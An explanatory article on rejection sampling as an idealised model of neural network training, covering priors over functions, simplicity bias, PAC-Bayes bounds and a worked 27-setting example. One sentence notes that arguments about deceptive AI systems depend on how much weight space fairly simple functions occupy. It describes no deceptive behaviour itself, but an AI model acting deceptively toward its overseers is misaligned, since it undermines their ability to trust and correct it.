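# Rejection sampling as a model of neural network training, and where the model fails

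## Gradient descent and rejection sampling as two ways to find a low-loss network

Rejection sampling is a general statistical method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly, by drawing from an easier one and discarding every draw that fails some test. Applied to a neural network, it means setting all the adjustable numbers at random, checking whether the network fits the training data, and starting again if it does not. This is a very crude way of learning, and nobody builds useful systems with it. Some researchers still use it as a model of ordinary training because it replaces a hard question (which of the many networks that fit the data will training produce?) with one that looks easier (how much room does each of them take up among all possible settings?). People have also used the model in arguments about the safety of AI systems, so its accuracy matters outside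 learning theory.

### How training normally works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, adds up the products and an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and offsets are the network's weights, and the layout of units and connections is its architecture. We can think of one complete setting of the weights, written θ, as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

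The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the training data. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong.

Training starts from a random initialisation, a draw of every weight from some simple distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times:

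θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, so each step takes less computation but uses only an estimate of the full gradient. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), if the step size stays constant, the weights first move toward a minimum of the loss and then bounce around near it.

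Most networks in practical use have been overparameterised, which *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines as having many more weights than training examples. Such a network can usually fit its training set in an enormous number of ways that differ on inputs outside the training set. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of these fits over another. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the narrower term "implicit bias" for the bias that gradient-based training has even without an explicit penalty in the loss.

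### The puzzle of random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made it hard to deny that some such preference exists with a simple test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image classifiers without changing any of the training settings. Without data augmentation or weight decay (two common ways to reduce overfitting), a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the random and the true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance, after training on the random labels, and 85.75% after training on the true ones. The random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million images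 and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

Classical learning theory explains good performance on unseen data by the limits of the learner. If a class of functions is too limited to fit noise but still fits the data, the fitted function probably reflects a real pattern. That explanation doesn't apply to a network that fits noise perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. So neither the range of functions the network can express nor its perfect training score explains its 85.75% accuracy on unseen data. Some other factor determines which of the functions that fit the training data is chosen, and on real data it favours functions that generalize well.

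In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with three hidden layers and about 1.74 million weights also fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but it classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly. It was slightly larger than the Inception network and was trained on the same images under the same conditions, so the architecture evidently has a good deal to do with which zero-error network training finds. The comparison doesn't show how. The architecture might act directly, by giving functions that generalize well more of the weight space, or it might change the route that SGD takes through that space.

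Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialisation. With true labels, the 20 networks made similar predictions on test images. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. The label a test image received depended on the initialisation, and all ten labels were about equally common across initialisations. Fitting the training data therefore does not determine which function a network learns. With true labels something else does, and it worked in much the same way from all 20 initialisations.

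### Rejection sampling as a learning algorithm

One way to find out how much of the selection depends on SGD's route is to imagine learning without any route. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, write the procedure out under the name Guess and Check:

1. Fix a probability distribution over weights, the prior, before looking at the data.
2. Draw a complete setting of the weights from the prior.
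3. Run the network on the training set. If it meets the loss constraint, meaning that its training loss lies below a chosen threshold, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise discard the draw and go back to step 2.

Their main analysis requires zero training error, the strictest common constraint, and they note that the method extends to a looser threshold. With zero error required, rejection sampling discards a network that gets 99% of the training examples right, just as it discards one that gets 10% right. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so neither network improves the next guess.

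Rejection sampling returns a network with the same distribution as a single draw from the prior conditioned on the loss constraint. Let p be the probability that a single draw meets the constraint, and let A be any region of weight space. The probability that the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t both passes and lies in A is (1 − p)^(t−1) × P(A and pass). Summing over all t gives P(A and pass)/p, which is the conditional probability of A given a pass. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) also relies on this equivalence.

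No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space, so although the prior is often described as uniform, Buzaglo and colleagues use priors that resemble standard initialisations, such as a Gaussian in each layer or a uniform distribution over a box. In practice, rejection sampling and SGD can therefore begin with the same random draw. If the draw does not fit the data, rejection sampling discards it, while SGD adjusts it to improve the fit.

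### Three probabilities over functions

A comparison of the two methods should concern the functions they find, since two different weight settings can compute exactly the same function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, supply the standard vocabulary. The parameter-function map M takes a weight setting θ to the function that the network computes with those weights. Given a distribution P_par(θ) over weights, the prior over functions is

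P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

where the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. If the weights come uniformly from a box, P(f) is simply the fraction of the box's volume that f occupies.

Now bring in a training set S. Let P(S|f) be 1 if f gives the right label for every example in S, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

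P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S, which equals the acceptance probability p above. For functions that fit, the numerator is P(f). Conditioning on the data therefore removes every function that makes a training mistake and rescales the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. If f and g both fit S and f was a thousand times as probable as g before conditioning, it still is afterwards. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution, P_B(f|S).

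The optimiser distribution describes what training finds:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_f) = f] P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P_init(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

Here θ_i is the initial setting, P_init is the distribution it comes from, and θ_f is the setting at which training stops. The middle factor contains everything about the optimiser, including the step size, batch size, order of the data and stopping rule. Mingard and colleagues normally stop after the first full pass through the data that ends with zero training error, and they discard runs that never reach zero error. One can think of P_OPT(f|S) as the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at f.

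Strictly speaking, two networks that differ on a single possible image compute different functions, and nobody could count functions defined that way. Mingard and colleagues therefore identify a function with the labels it gives to a fixed, finite test set. With two classes and 100 test images there are 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30, but the common ones appear more than once in a sample of 10,000 to a million trained networks. Under this definition, agreement between P_B and P_OPT is agreement only on those test inputs.

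With these definitions, the dispute over the idealisation is about how close P_OPT(f|S) is to P_B(f|S). If they differ greatly, the optimiser is an important source of inductive bias. If they are close across many architectures and datasets, most of the bias comes from the prior P(f), and the optimiser is mainly a fast way to get a sample.

### Hard and soft versions of the constraint

The posterior above assigns probability zero to any network that fails the loss constraint and weights the rest in proportion to their prior probability. Papers set the loss threshold in different ways. For real-valued outputs, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, accept any network whose outputs all lie within a tolerance τ of the training targets, and suggest treating τ as a numerical precision such as 10^-6. Without some tolerance, the accepted networks would generally occupy zero volume.

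*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) explains why, for classification, zero training error is often a better constraint than a small cross-entropy loss. If a ReLU network without offsets already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten makes all the outputs ten times larger. The classifications stay the same, but the cross-entropy falls towards zero. A threshold on the loss would therefore partly be a threshold on the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the classes the network predicts.

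There is also a soft version, which the literature on Bayesian neural networks uses more often. It gives every weight setting some probability and lets the probability fall as the loss rises:

P(θ|S) ∝ P_par(θ) exp(−L(θ))

with L here the loss summed over the training examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) writes it as exp(−C), where C is the summed loss together with a regularising penalty on the weights that does the work of the prior. Rejection sampling can handle this case too: draw from the prior and accept with probability exp(−L(θ)), provided that the loss is never negative. Another way to sample the soft posterior is Langevin dynamics, a process that follows the gradient downhill while adding random noise of a fixed strength, and the likeness of that process to SGD is one reason for interest in the soft version.

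The soft and hard posteriors can assign different probabilities to the same network. Under a soft posterior with cross-entropy loss, a network with one training mistake keeps some probability, and of two networks with no mistakes, the more confident one gains probability relative to the other. A constant β that multiplies the loss inside the exponential controls how strongly differences in loss affect the probabilities. If the loss counts training mistakes and some networks make none, the soft posterior approaches the hard one as β grows. Madhow and Wang also study a mixed form, a soft distribution built on cross-entropy and restricted to networks that classify all the training data correctly.

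### Why the idealisation attracts theorists

P_B(f|S) depends only on the prior over weights, the architecture and the training data, and not on the step size, the batch size, the order of examples or when training stops. Proving something about networks trained by gradient descent requires following a long, noisy path over a complicated loss surface. Questions about rejection sampling are instead about volumes of weight space, which can often be analyzed by counting.

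The idea predates the current debate. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) modelled learning in layered networks by going through a whole ensemble of networks with binary weights. In this model the learning curve, which plots average performance on new inputs against the number of training examples, depended only on how generalisation ability was distributed over the ensemble before any learning took place.

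A short argument from Buzaglo and colleagues shows how much the simplification buys. Imagine drawing the entire sequence of guesses before seeing the data; the procedure then just returns the first network on the list that fits. Let p* be the probability that a random draw agrees with the true labelling rule on essentially all inputs. Such a network appears after about 1/p* draws on average, and it always fits, so the search rarely goes much further down the list than that. A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below exp(−εN). With about 1/p* candidates, the chance that any bad one slips through is at most about exp(−εN)/p*. This is small once N exceeds log(1/p*)/ε by a modest margin. Their exact statement is that

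N > (log(1/p*) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples suffice for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of weights does not enter except through p*, and gradients do not enter at all.

Madhow and Wang make the most modest use of rejection sampling, as a baseline that need not resemble SGD. They call a uniformly random choice among the networks that fit the training data the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and they study it to isolate the part of generalisation that does not depend on the optimiser.

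The volume hypothesis is the stronger claim that, among low-loss solutions, training finds each roughly in proportion to the share of weight space it occupies. Alexander and colleagues use the same name for a different claim, that among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that do not. Their claim is only about volume, so it could be true even if SGD tended to find solutions elsewhere in weight space. Rejection sampling would then generalise well but still be a poor model of SGD.

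### A worked example with 27 settings

A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The unit outputs 1 if b + w1x1 + w2x2 exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. The parameters b, w1 and w2 each take the value −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes 27 equally likely settings. The training set has two examples, f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,0) = 0, and the other two inputs, (0,1) and (1,1), are the test set. Each function is written as a string of four digits, which are its outputs on 00, 10, 01 and 11, in that order. Four strings fit the training data: 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0001.

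The first training example requires b ≤ 0 and the second requires b + w1 ≤ 0. With b = −1, any value of w1 works, which allows nine settings. With b = 0, w1 must be 0 or −1, which allows six more. Rejection sampling therefore accepts 15 settings.

Of the nine settings with b = −1, only the one with w1 = w2 = 1 outputs a 1, and it does so only on input 11, so it computes 0001. Of the six settings with b = 0, only the two with w2 = 1 output a 1. With w1 = 0, the unit outputs 1 on both test inputs and computes 0011. With w1 = −1, the weights cancel on input 11, so the unit computes 0010. The remaining 12 accepted settings all compute 0000.

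P(0000) = 12/27, the other three functions have P(f) = 1/27 each, and P(S) = 15/27. Dividing each P(f) by P(S) gives a posterior of 12/15, or 80%, for 0000 and 1/15, or 6.7%, for each of the others. Weighting the four fitting functions equally would give each 25%. The uneven posterior comes entirely from the parameter-function map, because the prior over weights was flat.

We can also train the same unit with the perceptron rule, which visits the training examples in turn. When the unit outputs 1 instead of 0, the rule subtracts 1 from b, x1 from w1 and x2 from w2. It would add them after the opposite mistake, which cannot happen here because both labels are 0. The rule stops when the unit classifies both examples correctly. This is SGD with a batch of one example, a step size of one, and a loss equal to the amount by which the sum lies on the wrong side of zero.

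The rule leaves 15 of the 27 settings unchanged because they already fit. The other 12 form four groups of three, one for each pair of starting values of b and w1. The settings in a group differ only in w2, which the rule never changes because x2 = 0 in both training examples.

| Start (b, w1) | End, visiting 00 first | End, visiting 10 first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
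| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

A network that ends training at (−1, 0) computes 0000 for every value of w2. When w2 = 1, a network that ends at (0, 0) computes 0011, and one that ends at (0, −1) computes 0010. For the other two values of w2, both compute 0000. Adding the 15 settings that never moved gives the full count.

| Function | Rejection sampling (of 15) | Perceptron, 00 first (of 27) | Perceptron, 10 first (of 27) |
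|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 12 (80.0%) | 22 (81.5%) | 21 (77.8%) |
| 0010 | 1 (6.7%) | 2 (7.4%) | 3 (11.1%) |
| 0011 | 1 (6.7%) | 2 (7.4%) | 2 (7.4%) |
| 0001 | 1 (6.7%) | 1 (3.7%) | 1 (3.7%) |

Both methods are much more likely to produce 0000 than any other function, and by about the same margin. The posterior gives the other three functions equal probability, but the learner reaches 0010 up to three times as often as 0001. No run that starts at a different function ends at 0001, because 0001 needs b = −1 and w1 = 1, and the only correction that takes b from 0 to −1 also lowers w1. Visiting 10 first instead of 00 changes where two runs end, both with w2 = 1. The run from b = 1, w1 = 1 ends at 0011 instead of 0000, and the run from b = 1, w1 = 0 ends at 0010 instead of 0011. Order doesn't affect rejection sampling, because it checks both examples at once.

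Of the 27 settings, 15 make no training mistakes, six make one and six make two. The soft posterior weights each setting by exp(−β × mistakes), which puts 83% of the probability on the 15 settings that make no mistakes when β = 1, and 99.7% when β = 5.

The example illustrates the idea but is not evidence about deep networks. Some of the agreement is automatic, because more than half of the starting points already fit the data and training leaves them unchanged. Of the 12 starts that do move, nine or ten still end at 0000, depending on the order, but a learner with only three weights has little room to end up anywhere unexpected. In a large network on a real training set, almost no random start fits the data, so the outcome depends on where the optimiser moves the weights.

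### The cost of guessing

Rejection sampling takes 1/p draws on average to accept a network, where p is the acceptance probability. In the example this is 27/15, or 1.8. For real data the number of draws grows very quickly. Peleg and Hein estimate p as the fraction of drawn networks that are accepted, and they compare it with the probability that random guessing labels every example correctly. For n examples with two classes, that probability is 1/2^n, so random guessing takes about 65,000 draws on average for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32, doubling with each further example.

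Random networks do not behave exactly like random functions. They may succeed more often than random functions when the labels follow a simple pattern, but they can do worse on very small training sets, because many of them give the same answer to every input. Any network that computes the true rule passes however many examples there are, so p never falls below the p* of the argument above. But p* can be extremely small, and in practice the growing amount of computation has limited Peleg and Hein to two-class problems with at most 32 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or 24 from CIFAR-10.

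Rejection sampling is infeasible on a training set of ordinary size. Guessing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels at random succeeds with probability 10^-50,000. Even if a randomly sampled network were 40,000 orders of magnitude more likely to fit the labels, rejection sampling would still need about 10^10,000 draws. Researchers therefore have to approximate P_B(f|S) by other means for networks of practical size, and the reliability of any comparison with SGD at that scale depends on how accurate the approximation is.

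## Why randomly drawn weights favour simple functions

How well rejection sampling does on new inputs depends on the prior over functions. Boolean functions of seven inputs, for example, assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. If every such function had the same prior probability and the training set fixed the output on 64 of the strings, about 2 × 10^19 functions would still fit, and exactly half of them would output 1 on any given unseen string. Rejection sampling would pick one of these functions at random and get about half of the unseen strings wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues simulated such a learner in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), and it did no better than chance.

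A network with random weights has a very different prior. The parameter-function map is many-to-one, and the number of settings per function varies enormously. Even in the 27-setting example, 12 settings computed 0000 and only one computed 0001.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes a network simple enough to analyse by counting. Each hidden unit tests a clause, such as "input 1 is on and input 4 is off", and the network outputs 1 if at least one clause holds. A coin flip then decides whether to swap all the output 0s and 1s. Each first-layer weight is 1, −1 or 0 with equal probability. A weight of 1 means the clause requires that input to be on, −1 means it requires the input to be off, and 0 leaves the input out of the clause. With seven inputs, 64 hidden units are enough to express every function.

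For any one of the 128 strings, each weight is compatible with probability 2/3, so a given clause holds with probability (2/3)^7, or about 6%. On average, nearly four of the 64 clauses hold, and the chance that none holds is only 2%. A typical draw therefore gives the same output on almost every string. With 20 inputs and the number of hidden units needed to express every function of them, the average rises to about 158 clauses. Mingard proves that the probability of drawing a constant function approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. Few weight settings produce an irregular function, because its clauses must hold on exactly the right strings.

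This count doesn't apply directly to ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and no clauses. Researchers have instead had to draw weights at random and see which functions result.

### The Boolean experiment

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis used a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one Boolean output. There are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and they checked that the network can express almost all of them. They drew the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, 10^10 times for one distribution and 10^7 times for the others, and counted how often each function appeared.

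The common functions appeared many times in 10^10 draws. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would be roughly 10^-19. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most frequent function has probability 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). The choice of distribution over weights made very little difference.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude. They get this figure by extending Zipf's law to all 2^128 functions, since 10^10 draws are too few to observe such a range. The extrapolation has some support, because the constant 89 comes from requiring the probabilities of all the functions, seen and unseen, to add up to 1, rather than from a fit. Mingard finds the same agreement for networks that assign binary labels to 100 data points. In that case, a slightly steeper law, with the rank raised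 to the power 1.1, would need a constant seven times as large.

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and applied a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads. A string with many repeats needs few dictionary entries. They averaged the number of entries from reading the string forward and backward, then multiplied the average by log2(128) = 7. They assigned the two constant strings a complexity of 7. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to input changes.

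Part of the effect is a bias towards functions that output almost only 0s or almost only 1s. These functions have low entropy, which for a Boolean function is −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs on which it outputs 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) argues that random networks favour such low-entropy functions. Low entropy and simplicity overlap but are not the same thing. A function that copies its first input has a very short description, but it has the highest possible entropy because it outputs 1 on half of its inputs.

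### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

The theoretical argument for simplicity bias is an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Ideally, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the function's probability.

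The bound follows from a coding argument. Given the parameter-function map, one can compute the probability of every function and assign shorter code words to more probable ones, so that f gets a code word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. A program containing a description of the map and this code word can print f. So K(f) is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus the length of the map's description, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. The bound is useful only if the map is much simpler than the functions it produces. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that for reasonable architectures the map's description grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while a typical function's description grows exponentially. They also require that many parameter settings produce each function, that the map be nonlinear, and that it not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs.

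The argument shows that a probable function must have a short description, but not that a function with a short description must be probable. In Mingard's clause network, for example, copying input 1 requires every one of the 64 clauses to require that input to be on, which has a probability of about 3^-64, or 3 × 10^-31. The function that outputs 1 unless all seven inputs are off has a longer formula, which names seven inputs instead of one, but it is far more probable. It needs each clause to require at least one input to be on, and all 64 clauses do so about 2% of the time. Each of the other 127 input strings must also satisfy at least one clause, which lowers the probability further, but by far less than the 29 orders of magnitude separating the two figures. Dingle and colleagues show that a randomly drawn function will usually lie near its ceiling, but this result concerns typical draws,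 so many simple functions could still lie far below theirs.

K(f) also has to be approximated, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing whether each shorter program halts, which no general method can determine. The value of K(f) also depends on the programming language, up to a constant that may be large compared with 128 bits. Lempel-Ziv complexity is a usable substitute, but it varies with the order in which one lists the inputs, which is not a property of the function. It also rates the digits of π as highly complex, although a short program prints them.

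### From a favourable prior to a bound on error

PAC-Bayes theorems use a prior to derive guarantees about performance on new data. For rejection sampling, as in the argument from Buzaglo and colleagues, a function with an error rate above ε fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over possible training sets, the high-error functions that fit therefore hold at most (1 − ε)^m of the prior mass. The posterior divides their mass by P(S), the total prior mass of functions that fit. If P(S) is much larger than (1 − ε)^m, high-error functions can have only a tiny share of the posterior.

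The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where ε is now the average error of a network drawn from the posterior. Unlike the earlier argument with p*, it doesn't refer to the unknown true rule, and one can estimate P(S) from the training set alone. They did so for 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. Since they couldn't sample anything so rare, they calculated P(S) from a Gaussian process, which is what a network with random weights becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide. The table gives their bounds and measured errors for a four-layer convolutional network. The values of P(S) follow from the formula with δ = 0.05, and the first row shows what a uniform prior over labellings would give.

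| Training set | P(S), approximately | Bound on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, uniform prior | 10^-3,010 | 0.50 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 10^-2,880 | 0.485 | 0.320 |
| MNIST | 10^-620 | 0.134 | 0.023 |

A probability of 10^-620 is about 2,390 orders of magnitude higher than coin flipping would give, which is enough to lower the bound from 50% to 13%. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, P(S) fell, and the bound and the measured error rose together.

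There are two reasons for caution. The measured errors come from networks trained by SGD, whereas the theorem covers draws from the posterior, so the comparison assumes that the two distributions are close (later measurements found that they agree to first order). The bound also depends on the width of the prior over weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of the weights in trained networks was an order of magnitude smaller than they had assumed. With the measured variance, the bounds were above 50% at every level of label noise. They rightly note that the prior that best models SGD cannot necessarily be inferred from the weights of trained networks, but the good bounds still rest partly on a choice of prior that nobody has derived from training itself.

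### Architecture, activation and weight scale

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that not every kind of random network favours simple functions. They drew the weights of many small networks from uniform distributions and computed each network's output on a regular grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of the outputs using Lempel-Ziv compression, the average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, and the average order in a decomposition into polynomials. The last two measures are higher for functions that oscillate rapidly.

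Virtually all random networks with ReLU units had low complexity, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks with close relatives of the ReLU also had low complexity, though it rose slightly with depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, depth and large weights raised complexity greatly. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values with one another, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect.

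Teney and colleagues also built a network that, with random weights, computes functions with a uniform frequency spectrum, which look like white noise. Gradient descent can fit data with this network, but the trained network is practically useless on new inputs. They also drew random weights for GPT-2, an early language model, and used it to generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly simple, and they became simpler with ReLU units and more complex with tanh or sine units. So the bias is not limited to toy networks, although producing repetitive strings before training is very different from having a useful preference among the functions that a trained model might compute.

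Tanh networks allow a better experiment because they are sensitive to weight scale. A tanh unit maps its summed input to a value between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, the unit operates in the nearly linear middle of that range, but large weights push its output mostly towards −1 or 1. In a deep network with large weights, two almost identical inputs can produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and they call the small-weight regime ordered. Mingard and colleagues took a ten-layer tanh network on the seven-input Boolean problem and varied σ_w, the parameter that sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the network's prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the simplicity bias weakened as σ_w grew.

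The bias towards simple functions remained strong at σ_w = 8, where the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet the vast majority of random draws were complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^-K, the two effects cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, which is nearly what happened at σ_w = 1. If P(f) instead falls as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of the functions at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so a random draw is about a million times as likely to have K = 120 as K = 20.

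When Mingard and colleagues trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the strings, the one with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse on simple targets. Raising σ_w also raised the test error of tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changing the initial weights affects both the prior and how training proceeds, so a difference in test error alone wouldn't show that the prior was responsible. But in the Boolean case, Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions by combining the measured prior over complexity with the chance that functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions captured the main differences between the two networks.

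Mingard's thesis examines how strong the bias must be by supposing that P(f) is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the function's rank. For α below 1, he proves that the test error of Bayesian learning has a floor above zero, even if the functions are ranked in the best possible order for the target. With α = 0.8 and half of all inputs in the training set, the floor is about 5%. There is no such floor at α = 1, which is Zipf's law, and he finds that fully connected, convolutional and several other kinds of network follow this law. But following Zipf's law is not sufficient for good generalisation. He also describes a prior that follows it but contains no information about the inputs, so it cannot help with any task. Fully connected and convolutional networks follow almost the same curve but rank the functions differently. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw such different test accuracy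 from two architectures that both fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly.

### Weight decay and formula length

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, strengthens the bias towards simple functions. In Mingard's clause network, each non-zero first-layer weight represents one input in one clause, so the minimum number needed to compute f equals K_DNF(f), the length of the shortest DNF formula for f. A penalty of strength λ then multiplies the posterior probability of f by approximately exp(−λK_DNF(f)).

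Mingard tested this on parity functions, using a random walk that samples weights from a soft posterior. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the first k inputs are on. Without the penalty, the sampler eventually learned parities of up to four inputs but never did better than chance on those of six or seven. With the penalty, accuracy improved for parities of up to four inputs, and for four-input parity the weights converged to the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. The formulas for longer parities are so long that the penalty no longer helps. Rejection sampling could reproduce this effect only by drawing from a different prior, one that favours small weights, so the distribution of initial weights is not always the right prior for modelling training.

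### Is "simple" just whatever the architecture favours?

The measures of simplicity used in the experiments are compression length, frequency and formula length, all defined without reference to a network's prior. This avoids the circularity of calling a function simple because random networks often compute it. The prior could have failed to correlate with these measures, and for the white-noise network it did. Simple functions are also a tiny minority in any sense based on description length, because any language has fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits.

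The objection still has some force when the functions being compared are all fairly simple. Copying one input is about as simple as a function can be, yet the clause network almost never does it. Teney and colleagues found that some activations failed on a task even when tuned to a suitable level of complexity, and they concluded that their measures miss much of what distinguishes one architecture from another. General-purpose complexity seems to be a good guide to which functions a random network will almost never compute, but it is a poor guide to which of two fairly simple functions takes up more weight space. Arguments about deceptive AI systems usually depend on that second comparison.

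### Targets that are not simple

A preference for simplicity helps only if the target is simple. No learner beats any other on average over all possible targets, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In the Boolean experiments, networks with strong and weak simplicity bias both did badly on very complex targets. Mingard's sampler did worse on seven-input parity as it received more data. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on three versions of a modular arithmetic task, whose labels alternated at increasing rates as the inputs changed. The networks fit the training data in every version but generalised only in the one with the slowest alternation. Networks with some other activations, scaled to favour higher complexity, learned all three.

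Defenders of the simplicity account reply that real data are structured. We can use P(S) to check this for a given dataset without a theory of what the world is like. Compared with random labels, MNIST labels are far more probable under the prior, and CIFAR-10 labels are somewhat more probable. This answers the objection for test data that resemble the training data, the only kind a PAC-Bayes bound covers.

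The bias towards simple functions doesn't explain generalisation to data that differ from the training data. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits beside a coloured band, with labels that could be predicted equally well from the digit or the colour. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, and accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate level of complexity. Both solutions fit the training set, but the prior favours the one that fails when the colour no longer matches the digit. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes that when a very simple solution appears to solve a hard problem such as vision, even on held-out test data, it is most likely relying on a shortcut.

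## When gradient descent and rejection sampling agree exactly

A prior that favours simple functions explains which functions rejection sampling finds, but it explains which ones gradient descent finds only if gradient descent samples from something close to the posterior. For linear models, gradient descent can sample from the posterior exactly, and the proof is short enough that its assumptions are easy to see. Deep networks violate several of them.

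### Projection onto the solutions

A linear model outputs x·θ, the sum of its inputs x weighted by θ. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and the vector y contains the targets, the model fits the data exactly when Xθ = y. When there are more weights than examples, and no training input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many weight settings solve this equation. They form a flat surface in weight space.

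With the squared loss L(θ) = ½‖Xθ − y‖², the gradient is

∇L(θ) = Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

This is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. A gradient step can therefore move θ only along the training inputs, and the part of θ perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value. If the step size is small enough, the errors shrink to zero and the weights converge to

θ∞ = θ0 − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(Xθ0 − y)

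This is the orthogonal projection of the starting point θ0 onto the set of solutions, which is the solution closest to θ0. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive the same endpoint from a formula for the whole training path.

The gradient on a small batch is also a combination of training inputs, so if SGD reaches zero loss, it ends at the same point whatever the batch size or the order of the data. It can reach only one solution from each starting point. In the 27-setting example, the order of the data affected the perceptron's result because the perceptron rule stops at the first setting that classifies everything correctly, and it could reach several such settings.

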